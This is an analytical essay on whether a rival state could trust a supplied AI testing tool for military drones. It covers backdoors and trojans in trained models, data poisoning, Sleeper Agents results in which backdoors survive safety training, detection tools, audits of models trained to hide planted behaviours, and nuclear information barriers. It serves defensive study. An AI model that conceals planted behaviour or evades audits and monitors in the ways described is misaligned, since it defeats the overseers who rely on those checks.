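A finished drone-testing program would arrive in several parts. The main program runs the simulated missions and applies the rules, and it depends on libraries, which are ready-made code from other developers. A trained model might judge whether a flight looked acceptable. The supplier would also send the test missions, a way of installing updates and perhaps special hardware. The supplier could tamper with any of these parts, and the recipient's engineers would have to search each one in a different way.

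### From the program code to the hardware

Engineers would probably look at the main program first. A few added lines of code could skip a check after a certain date, stop the program, or copy test results into a file that later leaves the building. If the supplier provides the source code and the program is a few thousand lines long, a small team can read all of it, although the compiler that translates the code must be checked separately.

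The libraries are harder to check, mainly because they contain much more code. A simulator uses other people's code for physics, graphics and file handling, which can run to millions of lines. Someone could get an unstable drone through the test by making the simulated wind a little too gentle, without touching the code that determines whether the drone passes. The recipient can compare each library with its public version, if there is one, or replace it with a copy from another source.

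The trained model also comes with ordinary code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that turns those weights into answers. An attacker can also put malicious code in the model file that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence, but they work best on attacks that resemble earlier ones, and an intelligence service can write a new one.

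Test data can do harm even if nothing is hidden in it. Suppose the supplier knows that the recipient's drones get lost when an enemy jams satellite navigation over water, and leaves such missions out of the test set. The drones pass, and every file is what the supplier says it is. Reading the files won't reveal the problem unless the recipient notices that this type of mission is missing. The recipient's engineers can add their own missions, but they will tend to think of the dangers they already designed the drones to handle.

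Updates could introduce any of these problems later, because an inspection covers only the version inspected. The recipient can refuse updates, but then it keeps the faults they would have fixed. If it inspects each update instead, an urgent fix may have to wait weeks.

Special hardware supplied with the software, such as a plug-in security key or a processor card, could contain a transmitter or return wrong results for certain calculations. The same worry arises with devices for measuring warheads. Opening a chip usually destroys it, so engineers can only study a sample and hope that the others are the same. The recipient would do better to run the program on its own computers, and if the supplier objects, it should ask why.

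### A pass that should be a fail

Any of these parts could produce false assurance, where the tool passes a system that should fail. Suppose one in ten of the recipient's new versions of its drone software has a dangerous fault. An honest testing program misses 5 per cent of the faulty versions and never fails a sound one. After a pass, the probability of a dangerous fault is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55 per cent.

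If the supplier has rigged the program to pass everything, the probability after a pass is still 10 per cent, but the commander thinks it is about half of one per cent. He may then send the drones on missions for which he would never have used untested ones, and so end up worse off than if he had no program.

The recipient could easily expose a program that approved all software by planting known faults in its drone software and checking whether the program found them. If the program caught all 300 planted faults, the recipient could be about 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of faults of that kind. But a trojan would pass this trial unless one of the planted faults happened to come with the secret trigger.

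False assurance is also hard to recognise afterwards, whereas a kill switch that grounds a fleet makes it obvious that something is wrong with the tool. If a certified drone crashes, investigators will look for the fault in the drone, and when they find it they may conclude that the testing program missed it by accident, as even honest programs sometimes do.

### Why the trained model is the hardest part

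A reviewer can ask what each line of ordinary code is for, because a programmer wrote it for some purpose. But training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights of a model. It adjusts them together, often by the billion, so a rule such as "pass any flight with this marker" need not be stored in any one place where a reviewer could find it.

The recipient can instead run the model on a great many inputs and watch what it does. With the secret 64-bit trigger imagined earlier, a billion random inputs every second for a year would cover a share of

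(10^9 × 3.16 × 10^7) / 2^64 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.17 per cent of the possibilities. Real tests would be far slower. At one simulated mission a second, a computer gets through about 32 million in a year.

Real triggers may be easier to find than this, because a trained model seldom requires an exact match. If only 32 of the 64 bits mattered, about one random input in 4.3 billion would set off the fault, and a search running a billion tests a second would find one in a few seconds on average. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), even words that the attacker had not chosen produced harmful responses. The supplier must also be able to deliver the trigger in a war, for instance by painting a pattern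 on a ship or sending a radio signal, so the recipient can concentrate on inputs that an enemy could produce.

Other triggers are harder to find because they are not strings. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing, and others that need several elements at once. Random characters almost never form text about a topic, so the 64-bit calculation is of little use for these triggers. A tester would have to think of the right subject and present it to the model in the right way.

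### What cryptographers have proved

Cryptographers have asked whether even an expert with plenty of computing power could be sure of finding a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

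Their definition compares the company's model with one that an honest trainer would have produced by the same method. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives almost the same results on both:

|Pr[D(backdoored model) = "suspicious"] − Pr[D(honest model) = "suspicious"]| ≈ 0.

A test counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The difference has to shrink so quickly as the model grows that repeating the test any practical number of times would not help.

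The paper contains two main results. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An inspector who can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who examines the weights.

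The other result holds even if the inspector can see the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models: small networks with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on the same assumption. For another kind of network, the proof relies on a different unproven assumption.

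The 2022 paper did not settle the case that would matter most to a recipient, a backdoor in a large modern network that stays hidden from a full inspection. Developers train such networks through many rounds of small corrections, and the paper did not establish whether the backdoor would survive them. Nor did it show that a deep network such as a language model could contain one. Its claim of undetectability also covered only efficient tests, so a sufficiently powerful computer might in principle find the backdoor.

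Later work has closed some of these gaps. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can plant backdoors in certain deep networks that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect from the weights. The trainer can then find pairs of very different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output. An assurance tool with such a backdoor might give a forbidden flight nearly the same score as an acceptable one. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, because it requires a first layer of random numbers that training does not change and limits on how far the later layers can stretch or compress differences between inputs.

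Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one construction from the 2022 work: someone without the key could find more effective misleading inputs than the key provides. A separate 2024 result extends undetectable backdoors to some language models, but depends on cryptographic methods far too slow for practical use.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for the recipient. It concerns attackers who can plant a backdoor only by putting false labels on training examples. If that training teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat it and reconstruct the rule for recognising the trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

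But the defender's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a recipient inspecting a new tool has none. A supplier that delivers a finished model also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training, so it isn't limited to using false labels. The theorem is more useful against an outsider who has corrupted an honest supplier's data.

The recipient may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a small secret alteration to the input. This requires a good idea of how large the alteration might be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. The recipient could also require the trainer to prove that it followed an agreed method, using random numbers that it did not choose. This works better when the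 supplier only provides computing power than when the recipient wants the tool because of the supplier's expertise.

### Why retraining may not clean the model

A recipient might retrain the model on its own examples, hoping to remove whatever the supplier put there. "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether this kind of retraining works. The researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then applied the standard methods for making a model safe. These included training on good examples, training on people's ratings of answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them.

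The planted behaviour could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that describes the study, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. They then behaved well in more of the tests while keeping the backdoor. A recipient that retrained a supplied model and saw its test results improve could therefore become more confident in a model that still had a backdoor.

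More specialised methods have since been better at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which adversarial training applied to a model's internal signals, rather than only to its inputs, improved removal even when the defenders did not know the trigger. However, locating the relevant signals may not be enough. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language.

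A backdoor may come from someone other than the supplier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly constant as the training data grew, so they made up a smaller share of larger datasets. A third country could plant such documents where an honest supplier would collect them. Training a model domestically would not remove the risk if the recipient used the supplier's data.

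### Where detection stands

The largest public test of trojan detection was TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Government testers trained models, some clean and some with planted trojans, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The testers ran these programs on models the teams had never seen.

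According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), most of the successful programs worked in one of two ways. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean ones for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that could cause it. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew.

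A program that scores perfectly on one set of models can do badly on another, as one of the later rounds showed. The testers scored each program from 0.5, no better than guessing, to 1, which meant that it ranked every trojaned model as more suspicious than every clean one. Programs from four teams scored 1 on a set of language models in which every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the same four programs' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, a similar change had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so the size of the drop is hard to predict.

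An unreliable trigger might be good enough for a supplier state, because a trojan that works half the time would still let many ships past a fleet of drones.

TrojAI researchers also found accidental weaknesses that they call natural trojans. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass, and a picture of grass can then mislead it much as a planted trigger would. Natural trojans caused false alarms throughout the programme. They also create a diplomatic problem between rival states, because a recipient that finds one may accuse an honest supplier of sabotage, and a supplier that did plant a trojan can claim it arose by accident in training.

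Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models in February 2026. Models memorise some of their training text, and those with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them. The scanner therefore prompts the model to reproduce such text and picks out phrases that keep appearing. It then checks whether each phrase draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable, and it ranks the most suspicious phrases. The test models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors, or 87.8 per cent, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

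These results are good, but the samples are small. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The 41 backdoors all produced a fixed response, which is the kind the scanner handles best. It has more difficulty when the trigger produces varied output, such as computer code with different security holes each time.

A backdoor triggered by a topic can defeat the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

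A newer method tries to identify the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted phrases that made small models agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The method compares the suspect with the original model it was developed from and with a few clean models developed from the same original. It then ranks words by how unusually the changes in the weights affect them. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked word was part of the real trigger. But the method never identified the trigger in 24 models that Khilar had altered with the test in mind, and the backdoor still worked in 20 of those. A supplier could also refuse to provide the original model, or have trained its own from scratch, which would leave nothing to compare the suspect with.

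Earlier attempts to recover triggers did much worse. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in which the search methods recovered only about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly what random sentences achieved. Reese and colleagues describe another contest, in which competitors tried to reveal 16 trojans in an image-recognition model. One hundred people viewed the recovered images and tried to pick out the trigger from eight descriptions. With the images from one of the better entries, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 3 per cent recognised an apple. Guessing would have given about 12 per cent.

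A trojan may be easier to catch as it acts. A probe is a simple program that reads a running model's internal signals and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. TrojAI's testers built probes for 40 language models, and half of the probes scored above 0.99 on a scale like the one for the detection programs. The testers had trained these probes on examples containing the trigger, which a recipient would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that other probes scored above 0.99 without such examples in experiments on sleeper agents, but they may not work on other kinds of model or against a backdoor designed to evade them. A probe also has to be running when the trigger appears, and for an onboard monitor that may not be until it is in battle.

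Even the best of these detection rates is too low for the recipient in the earlier illustration, who began with a 20 per cent suspicion and needed an inspection that brought it below 1 per cent. If Microsoft's scanner would catch 87.8 per cent of backdoors in the supplied model and finds none, the suspicion falls only to about 3 per cent. Even that is optimistic, because researchers planted the 41 backdoors to test the scanner, while a state could obtain the published method and try its own backdoor against it first. The supplier would also have an advantage with larger models, because TrojAI did not cover models with more than about 7 billion weights and Microsoft's tests stopped at 14 billion.

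The recipient's best defence may be to avoid trained models where it can. A rule such as "the drone must stay inside this area" doesn't need one, because a few lines of readable code can compare the drone's position with a map. The recipient could ask for a tool that uses a trained model only for judgments that are hard to express in code, such as whether the drone correctly recognised a surrendering soldier. But those may be the judgments it most needs help with.

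### What isolation achieves

A recipient that cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit what the backdoor could do. Keeping the testing program off any network stops it from sending information directly to the supplier or receiving an order to shut down. This also disables any backdoor that must contact an outside computer before it acts. Kaneko excludes such backdoors from the proof because defending against them requires controlling the network rather than reconstructing a rule inside the model.

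Information can still leave in files that people carry out, so it helps to keep those files small. A list of passes and failures for 1,000 missions can hold at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little for the detailed record of a flight. This limit takes away some of the tool's value to the recipient, whose engineers would like to know why a drone failed. They can study the full record inside the room, as long as they do not send it to the supplier when they ask for help.

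An isolated program can still approve a faulty drone, and any trigger it needs may arrive in the flight recordings that the recipient uses it to assess. A monitor on board a drone is even more exposed to triggers, because its cameras will capture whatever the supplier's forces put in front of them.

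## What does an honest assurance tool reveal about the weapon it examines?

A recipient that somehow knew the drone-testing program had no backdoor might still hesitate to use it. Thorough testing produces a detailed record of when the drones fail, and an enemy could use that record to defeat them.

### Why testers need secrets

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has published many of its rules for testing its AI-enabled weapons. DoD's Manual 5000.101 (2024) directs testers to document the data and operating context that developers used to train a model, and to evaluate the consequences of its possible errors and vulnerabilities. DoD's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems also calls for the system's "performance envelope", the range of conditions in which it works acceptably.

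A trained model makes the envelope harder to find. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft may behave differently near the speed of sound, so they test it carefully there. According to the guidebook, usually no theory predicts where a trained model will suddenly go wrong, and its failures may be scattered through ordinary-looking conditions. Testers therefore have to search for failures, often using the result of one test to choose the next.

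To assess a drone, the program would need recordings from the drone's own sensors, because cleaner pictures would make its performance look better than it is. It would also need the rules for choosing targets to determine whether an attack on a fuel truck was a mistake. With the source code and weights, engineers can sometimes calculate a limit on a model's worst errors, which trial runs alone cannot establish. They can use records of earlier failures to decide where to look first. American developers summarise a model's known shortcomings in a document called a model card, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

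The tool must process the weapon's secrets, but its supplier does not have to see them or be present when it runs. How much an honest tool exposes therefore depends on the access it needs and on who can see its inputs and results.

| Access | Assurance it supports | What it exposes | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method only | The recipient can design better tests, but the method gives no evidence about a particular weapon | Nothing about the recipient's weapon; some of the supplier's concerns | Anyone who reads the method |
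| Questions and answers, without internal access | Finds common faults and some rare ones, but cannot rule out others | The weapon's responses to chosen inputs, which may be enough to build a rough copy | Whoever chooses the inputs and receives the answers |
| Test logs | Show where the weapon failed, so engineers can repair it or restrict its use | Operating limits, sensor quality and conditions that cause failure | The recipient's testers, and the supplier if they send it the logs |
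| Full access to code and weights | Allows checks of the program's logic and a closer search for faults | Most of the software's design; a copy would let an enemy rehearse attacks | Whoever operates the tool or obtains a copy |
| Continuous monitoring in service | Catches faults that appear after an update or in new conditions | Locations, tactics and the current state of the force | The weapon's operators and anyone else who receives the reports |

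Researchers who study the auditing of AI companies distinguish similar levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for questions and answers alone, "grey-box" for limited access to a model's internal signals, and "white-box" for full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data, source code and logs as a separate category, and reports that outside auditors often get only question-and-answer access.

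Continuous monitoring exposes the most about current operations, but a military has good reasons to want it. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), explains that software changes with each update, performance declines as conditions drift away from the training data, and adversaries adapt to a system's weaknesses. A test before deployment can miss all of these. But a rival supplier that also received the monitoring reports could use them to choose targets, as Washington reportedly did with intelligence gathered under cover of the UN inspections in Iraq.

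### How much do auditors lose without seeing inside?

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough to audit an AI system rigorously. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, still hold this view, partly because black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting backdoors.

The results in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) are more mixed. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. One of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent when it had the best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for reading the models' internal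 signals helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

Questioning a model may reveal almost nothing about other faults. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. Auditors using five standard question-based techniques never found this behavior unless they knew which politician to ask about. A check of the training data flagged the planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. An auditor looking for this kind of fault might learn more from the training data than from the weights.

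Both experiments used language models with deliberately hidden behaviour. Ordinary faults in a weapon may be easier to find from outside, because nobody has trained the weapon to conceal them. Liu and Yang (2026) tested faults closer to this kind in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They planted flaws, such as a risk factor that counted in the wrong direction, in 24 models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. With access only to the models' predictions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

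GPT-6 Astra also wrote a simplified copy of each model it audited. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copies scored 0.976 on average. Seeing the weights of two of the models hardly improved its copies of them, which scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. For simple systems like these, withholding the weights from the auditor reduces assurance only slightly, but it also protects few secrets.

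These models had only 25 inputs, whereas a drone's camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so copying a target-recognition system would take far more questions. But the supplier might not need a good copy, because inputs that mislead a rough copy often mislead the original too. The recipient can make copying harder by having its system answer only "target" or "no target", since more detailed answers reveal more about the system. According to Charnock and colleagues, the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers can be enough to work out its size and parts of its architecture.

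### A target-recognition system in fog

To use invented figures, suppose the recipient's drones miss 4 per cent of armoured vehicles in clear air and 38 per cent when fog cuts visibility below one kilometre. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) reports that dense fog blurs objects seen from a high-flying drone, which makes the detector more likely to mistake background structures for targets. The recipient's drones might therefore also attack a barn.

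If one day in ten is foggy, the average miss rate is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 38% = 7.4%.

An enemy that knows fog makes the drones miss more tanks can attack on a foggy day instead of facing the average detection rate. The drones will detect about 48 of 50 tanks on a clear day, but only about 31 of 50 on a foggy day.

The test log would help the owner a great deal, because the owner could respond by grounding the drones in fog, adding a sensor that sees through fog better, or retraining the system. Work reviewed in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) suggests that training on bad-weather images generally helps more than cleaning up each image before the system analyses it. Retraining may make the system worse in clear weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines this tradeoff.

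A supplier that saw the same log would learn to attack in fog or make smoke. It might also infer from the steep rise in errors that the drones depend on ordinary cameras and have no backup radar. The labels on the test images would show which vehicles the recipient wants to recognise, probably including the supplier's own. If the log recorded false alarms, the supplier could build decoys resembling whatever caused them. Much of this information would lose its value once the recipient fixed the fault, but fitting a new sensor to a whole fleet could take years.

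If the recipient keeps the log and releases only a pass or fail, the supplier still learns something about the drones. It wrote the test, so it knows what a pass means, for example that the drones miss no more than 10 per cent of vehicles at any visibility down to one kilometre. If the drones fail, the supplier learns that they have some weakness, but not that fog is the cause.

Repeated tests could reveal the weakness, as a series of yes-or-no answers can in negative guidance. If the supplier may choose a new visibility limit for each test, six answers could identify the drones' limit among 64 possible values, such as 100 to 6,400 metres in steps of 100. The recipient should therefore agree on the test in advance and restrict how often the supplier learns a result. It should also be careful how it uses the drones afterwards, since keeping them on the ground every foggy morning would reveal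 the problem even without a log.

A pass or fail result is also only as reliable as whoever reports it. OpenAI has given METR, an outside evaluator, a similarly brief assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to accept this on trust, which a rival state would be much less willing to do. Partly for this reason, arms control researchers have worked on devices that show only an agreed result. But a supplier that only wants the recipient's drones to be safer does not need to know the result.

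### What the tests reveal about the supplier

The recipient can learn from the tool too. If 300 of the supplier's 1,000 test missions involve sunlight reflected from wet roads, the recipient's engineers may guess that the supplier's own drones once had trouble with wet roads, and perhaps still do. The supplier may just have had many such recordings, but the engineers could test their guess on the next of the supplier's drones they encountered.

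DoD's manual requires an independent set of test data that testers do not share even with the weapon's own developers. This prevents the developers from tuning a system to pass. If a supplier gave such a set to a rival, the rival's engineers could tune their drones to it. The manual also says that these tests should use existing scenarios, such as those from defence planning. A foreign government that received them could learn which wars DoD was preparing for.

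A cautious supplier would protect itself by removing its most revealing tests before sending the tool. But this could leave the same gaps as sabotage, and the recipient would have no way to tell which had happened.

Bucknall and colleagues think general software for running tests would be safer to share than the tests themselves. Their example is Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute to which users can add their own tests. Methods for drawing out a system's best performance are more sensitive, since a rival could use them to make its own systems more capable. But if a supplier shares only a framework, the recipient has to think of the dangerous cases itself, and it may have wanted the tool for help with those.

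Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. Such an environment would protect an honest supplier's test missions, but the recipient's drone software would have to process files that the recipient could not read. Any of those files could contain the trigger for a trojan.

### Can the recipient run the tool alone?

The simplest way for the recipient to guard against exposure is to install the tool on its own machines, keep all the logs and tell the supplier nothing. If the tool is honest, this works very well. The supplier's engineers never see the images or the results, so they learn nothing about how the weapon performs in fog.

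Much of today's testing software suits this arrangement. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes a collection of programs for American military testers. One alters images to see whether a model still recognises them, and another looks for mislabelled examples in the test data. A testing organisation can run such programs on its existing platform without sending its data to their developers.

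The arrangement is harder to maintain when something goes wrong. Suppose the program crashes, and the recipient's engineer reports that it cannot open 16-bit images of 640 by 512 pixels. Thermal cameras commonly use that format, so the supplier can guess that the drones carry one. If the supplier's engineers cannot reproduce the crash, they will probably ask for a sample image, then for the settings of the sensor that took it. These are normal technical support questions, and the American request for Pakistan's weapon designs may have begun in a similar way.

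Even if the tool works perfectly, the recipient may also need help interpreting its results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence about a hidden behaviour when tested separately, but did not help the AI investigator identify it. The investigator used them too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but minor irregularities, but about 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A military with little experience of such tools could waste months on reports like these, and would be tempted to ask the supplier which ones mattered.

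The recipient can get some help without discussing its own weapon. The supplier could deliver the tool with an invented drone and a set of known faults, and train the recipient's engineers on them. When the tool failed on the real drone, the engineers could try to reproduce the failure on the invented one and send only that version to the supplier. This would work for a file that won't open, because an engineer can make a blank image of the same size, though even the size reveals something. It would work less well for an unexplained failure in fog, because the engineers may not know which feature of the real drone to copy.

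## Can rivals build a measuring device that both of them trust?

Suppose a state promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead and shows foreign inspectors a sealed container that it says holds the warhead's plutonium. A radiation detector could check this without anyone opening the container, because plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays that specialists can use to estimate its amount and which isotopes (forms of the element with different masses) it contains. But a full reading would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The host (the state that owns the item) therefore wants the device to show as little as possible, while the inspecting party (the state that checks the declaration) wants to see enough to know that the host is not lying.

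Specialists try to satisfy both rivals with an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets a device measure a secret object and show only an agreed, non-secret result. The display is usually a few lights. One might turn green if a container holds more than two kilograms of plutonium and red if it holds less.

The host must certify that the device will not leak secrets, and the inspecting party must authenticate it by checking that its reports are true. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that the host demands total confidence in its check, while the inspecting party has to settle for "appropriate" confidence. They think two things reduce this imbalance: either side can veto the design, and under most treaties the host will be the inspecting party on the next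 visit.

### The hidden switch

Protecting the host's secrets and verifying the measurement would each be easy if the other did not matter. MacArthur and Wolford (2001) explain in *Information Barriers and Authentication* that a host interested only in secrecy could restrict access, and inspectors interested only in the truth could watch every signal from the detector. The information barrier has to hide those signals from the inspectors, who would otherwise use them to detect cheating.

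A dishonest host could exploit this by building in a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. An operator might trigger it by remote control, or a small magnet in the container's lid might set it off. The inspectors would see the same green light as for a real warhead, and they could not ask to see the readings behind it because the barrier exists to hide them.

Testing the device on plutonium of known mass provides limited assurance, because the host could leave a hidden switch off for the test and turn it on for the inspection. The test has to take place in the host's facility, and MacArthur and colleagues doubt that inspectors could put a sample in the device without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator that imitates the detector's signals would make inspectors less dependent on the host's samples, but it would leave the detectors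 themselves unchecked. American specialists demonstrated such a generator in November 2000 (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States*), but it could not imitate a large mass of plutonium.

### The American demonstrations

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, ran the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even when its shape or composition was still secret. At a first American demonstration in December 1997, only software kept the secret details from inspectors, and the specialists decided that they needed a more robust barrier.

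Los Alamos and Livermore built the next version, using ideas from all three parties, and showed it in June 1999. It checked whether plutonium was present, whether its mass exceeded a threshold, and whether it was weapons-grade, which the specialists defined as less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that the United States had not certified this prototype for use on secret items and that nobody had authenticated it. Its builders had combined different approaches to stimulate discussion, with a Windows desktop computer analysing the neutron data and a much simpler machine analysing the gamma-ray data.

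In August 2000, three American laboratories measured a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. Their device checked six properties in about an hour. Besides the three from 1999, it checked the plutonium's age and symmetry and confirmed that it was not an oxide. The builders chose a mass threshold of 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much. If anyone opened the shielded enclosure during a secret measurement, a security circuit would cut the power, erasing the data.

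The United States had certified this device, and its builders had documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it. But Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that the Russian visitors had no way to authenticate it. They watched the device measure two non-secret samples with the full data on display, then chose one to be measured again with the barrier in place. This showed that the barrier did not spoil a genuine measurement, but a hidden switch could still have produced the lights shown when the device measured the weapon component.

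Langner and colleagues also reported from the demonstrations that a fault in equipment behind a barrier can be very difficult to find, because the barrier hides the data that a technician would use. A device in a real storage facility would have to run for much longer than these prototypes did, and would need repairs.

Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories tried making a device mainly from commercial parts. They argued that many people had already tested these parts worldwide, and that neither side was likely to have tampered with equipment made for the general market. White judges that this made the device easier to build but harder to authenticate. The programs for the 2000 device could fit on a floppy disk. The later device needed about 400 megabytes of software, including a version of Windows, which is nearly 300 times what a floppy disk holds.

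### A Russian device with American observers

The Trilateral Initiative ended after elections brought new leaders to power in both countries. The nuclear consultant Thomas Shea says they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away." The initiative's technical work continued with American money under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, and produced a device called AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays).

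Accounts differ on how far AVNG was a joint design. Smith and MacArthur (2019) write in *AVNG* that all three parties to the initiative took part in the initial design, and that the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built the device. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) write in *AVNG Authentication Features* that VNIIEF designed and built it, working from jointly written specifications and discussing its progress with the Americans at many meetings. MacArthur and colleagues later judged that the project had explored some issues of joint development but was not a true example of it.

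AVNG checked the same three properties as the 1999 prototype, with a mass threshold of two kilograms. In open mode, a screen outside the barrier showed the full measurements of non-secret samples. In secure mode, only the lights worked. Tests in open mode would have given little assurance if the device could behave differently in secure mode, so the designers used two computers. Only the control computer received information about whether an item was secret, and it could not send any information to the measurement computer. The measurement computer therefore had to process every item in the same way, unless something in the radiation itself served as a signal.

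VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the measurements by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of them in the afternoons. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the observers made sure that the video was not an old recording. Each morning they handed the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

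The device's lights showed the correct result in every test. They also correctly showed that a decoy made from californium and europium contained no plutonium. At the observers' request, the operators tried to calibrate the device with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have. Russia had made four plutonium samples for the tests, but the day-by-day account includes measurements of only three. The fourth was at the threshold for both mass and isotopes, so it would have been the hardest to classify.

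The Russians had certified AVNG, but in the demonstration they did not use it on any secret item. For the only run in secure mode, they filled in the grooves that marked a container's contents as non-secret. The Americans could not take the device apart. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, admits that joint measurements on known samples were not an ideal form of authentication, though they gave the Americans some confidence.

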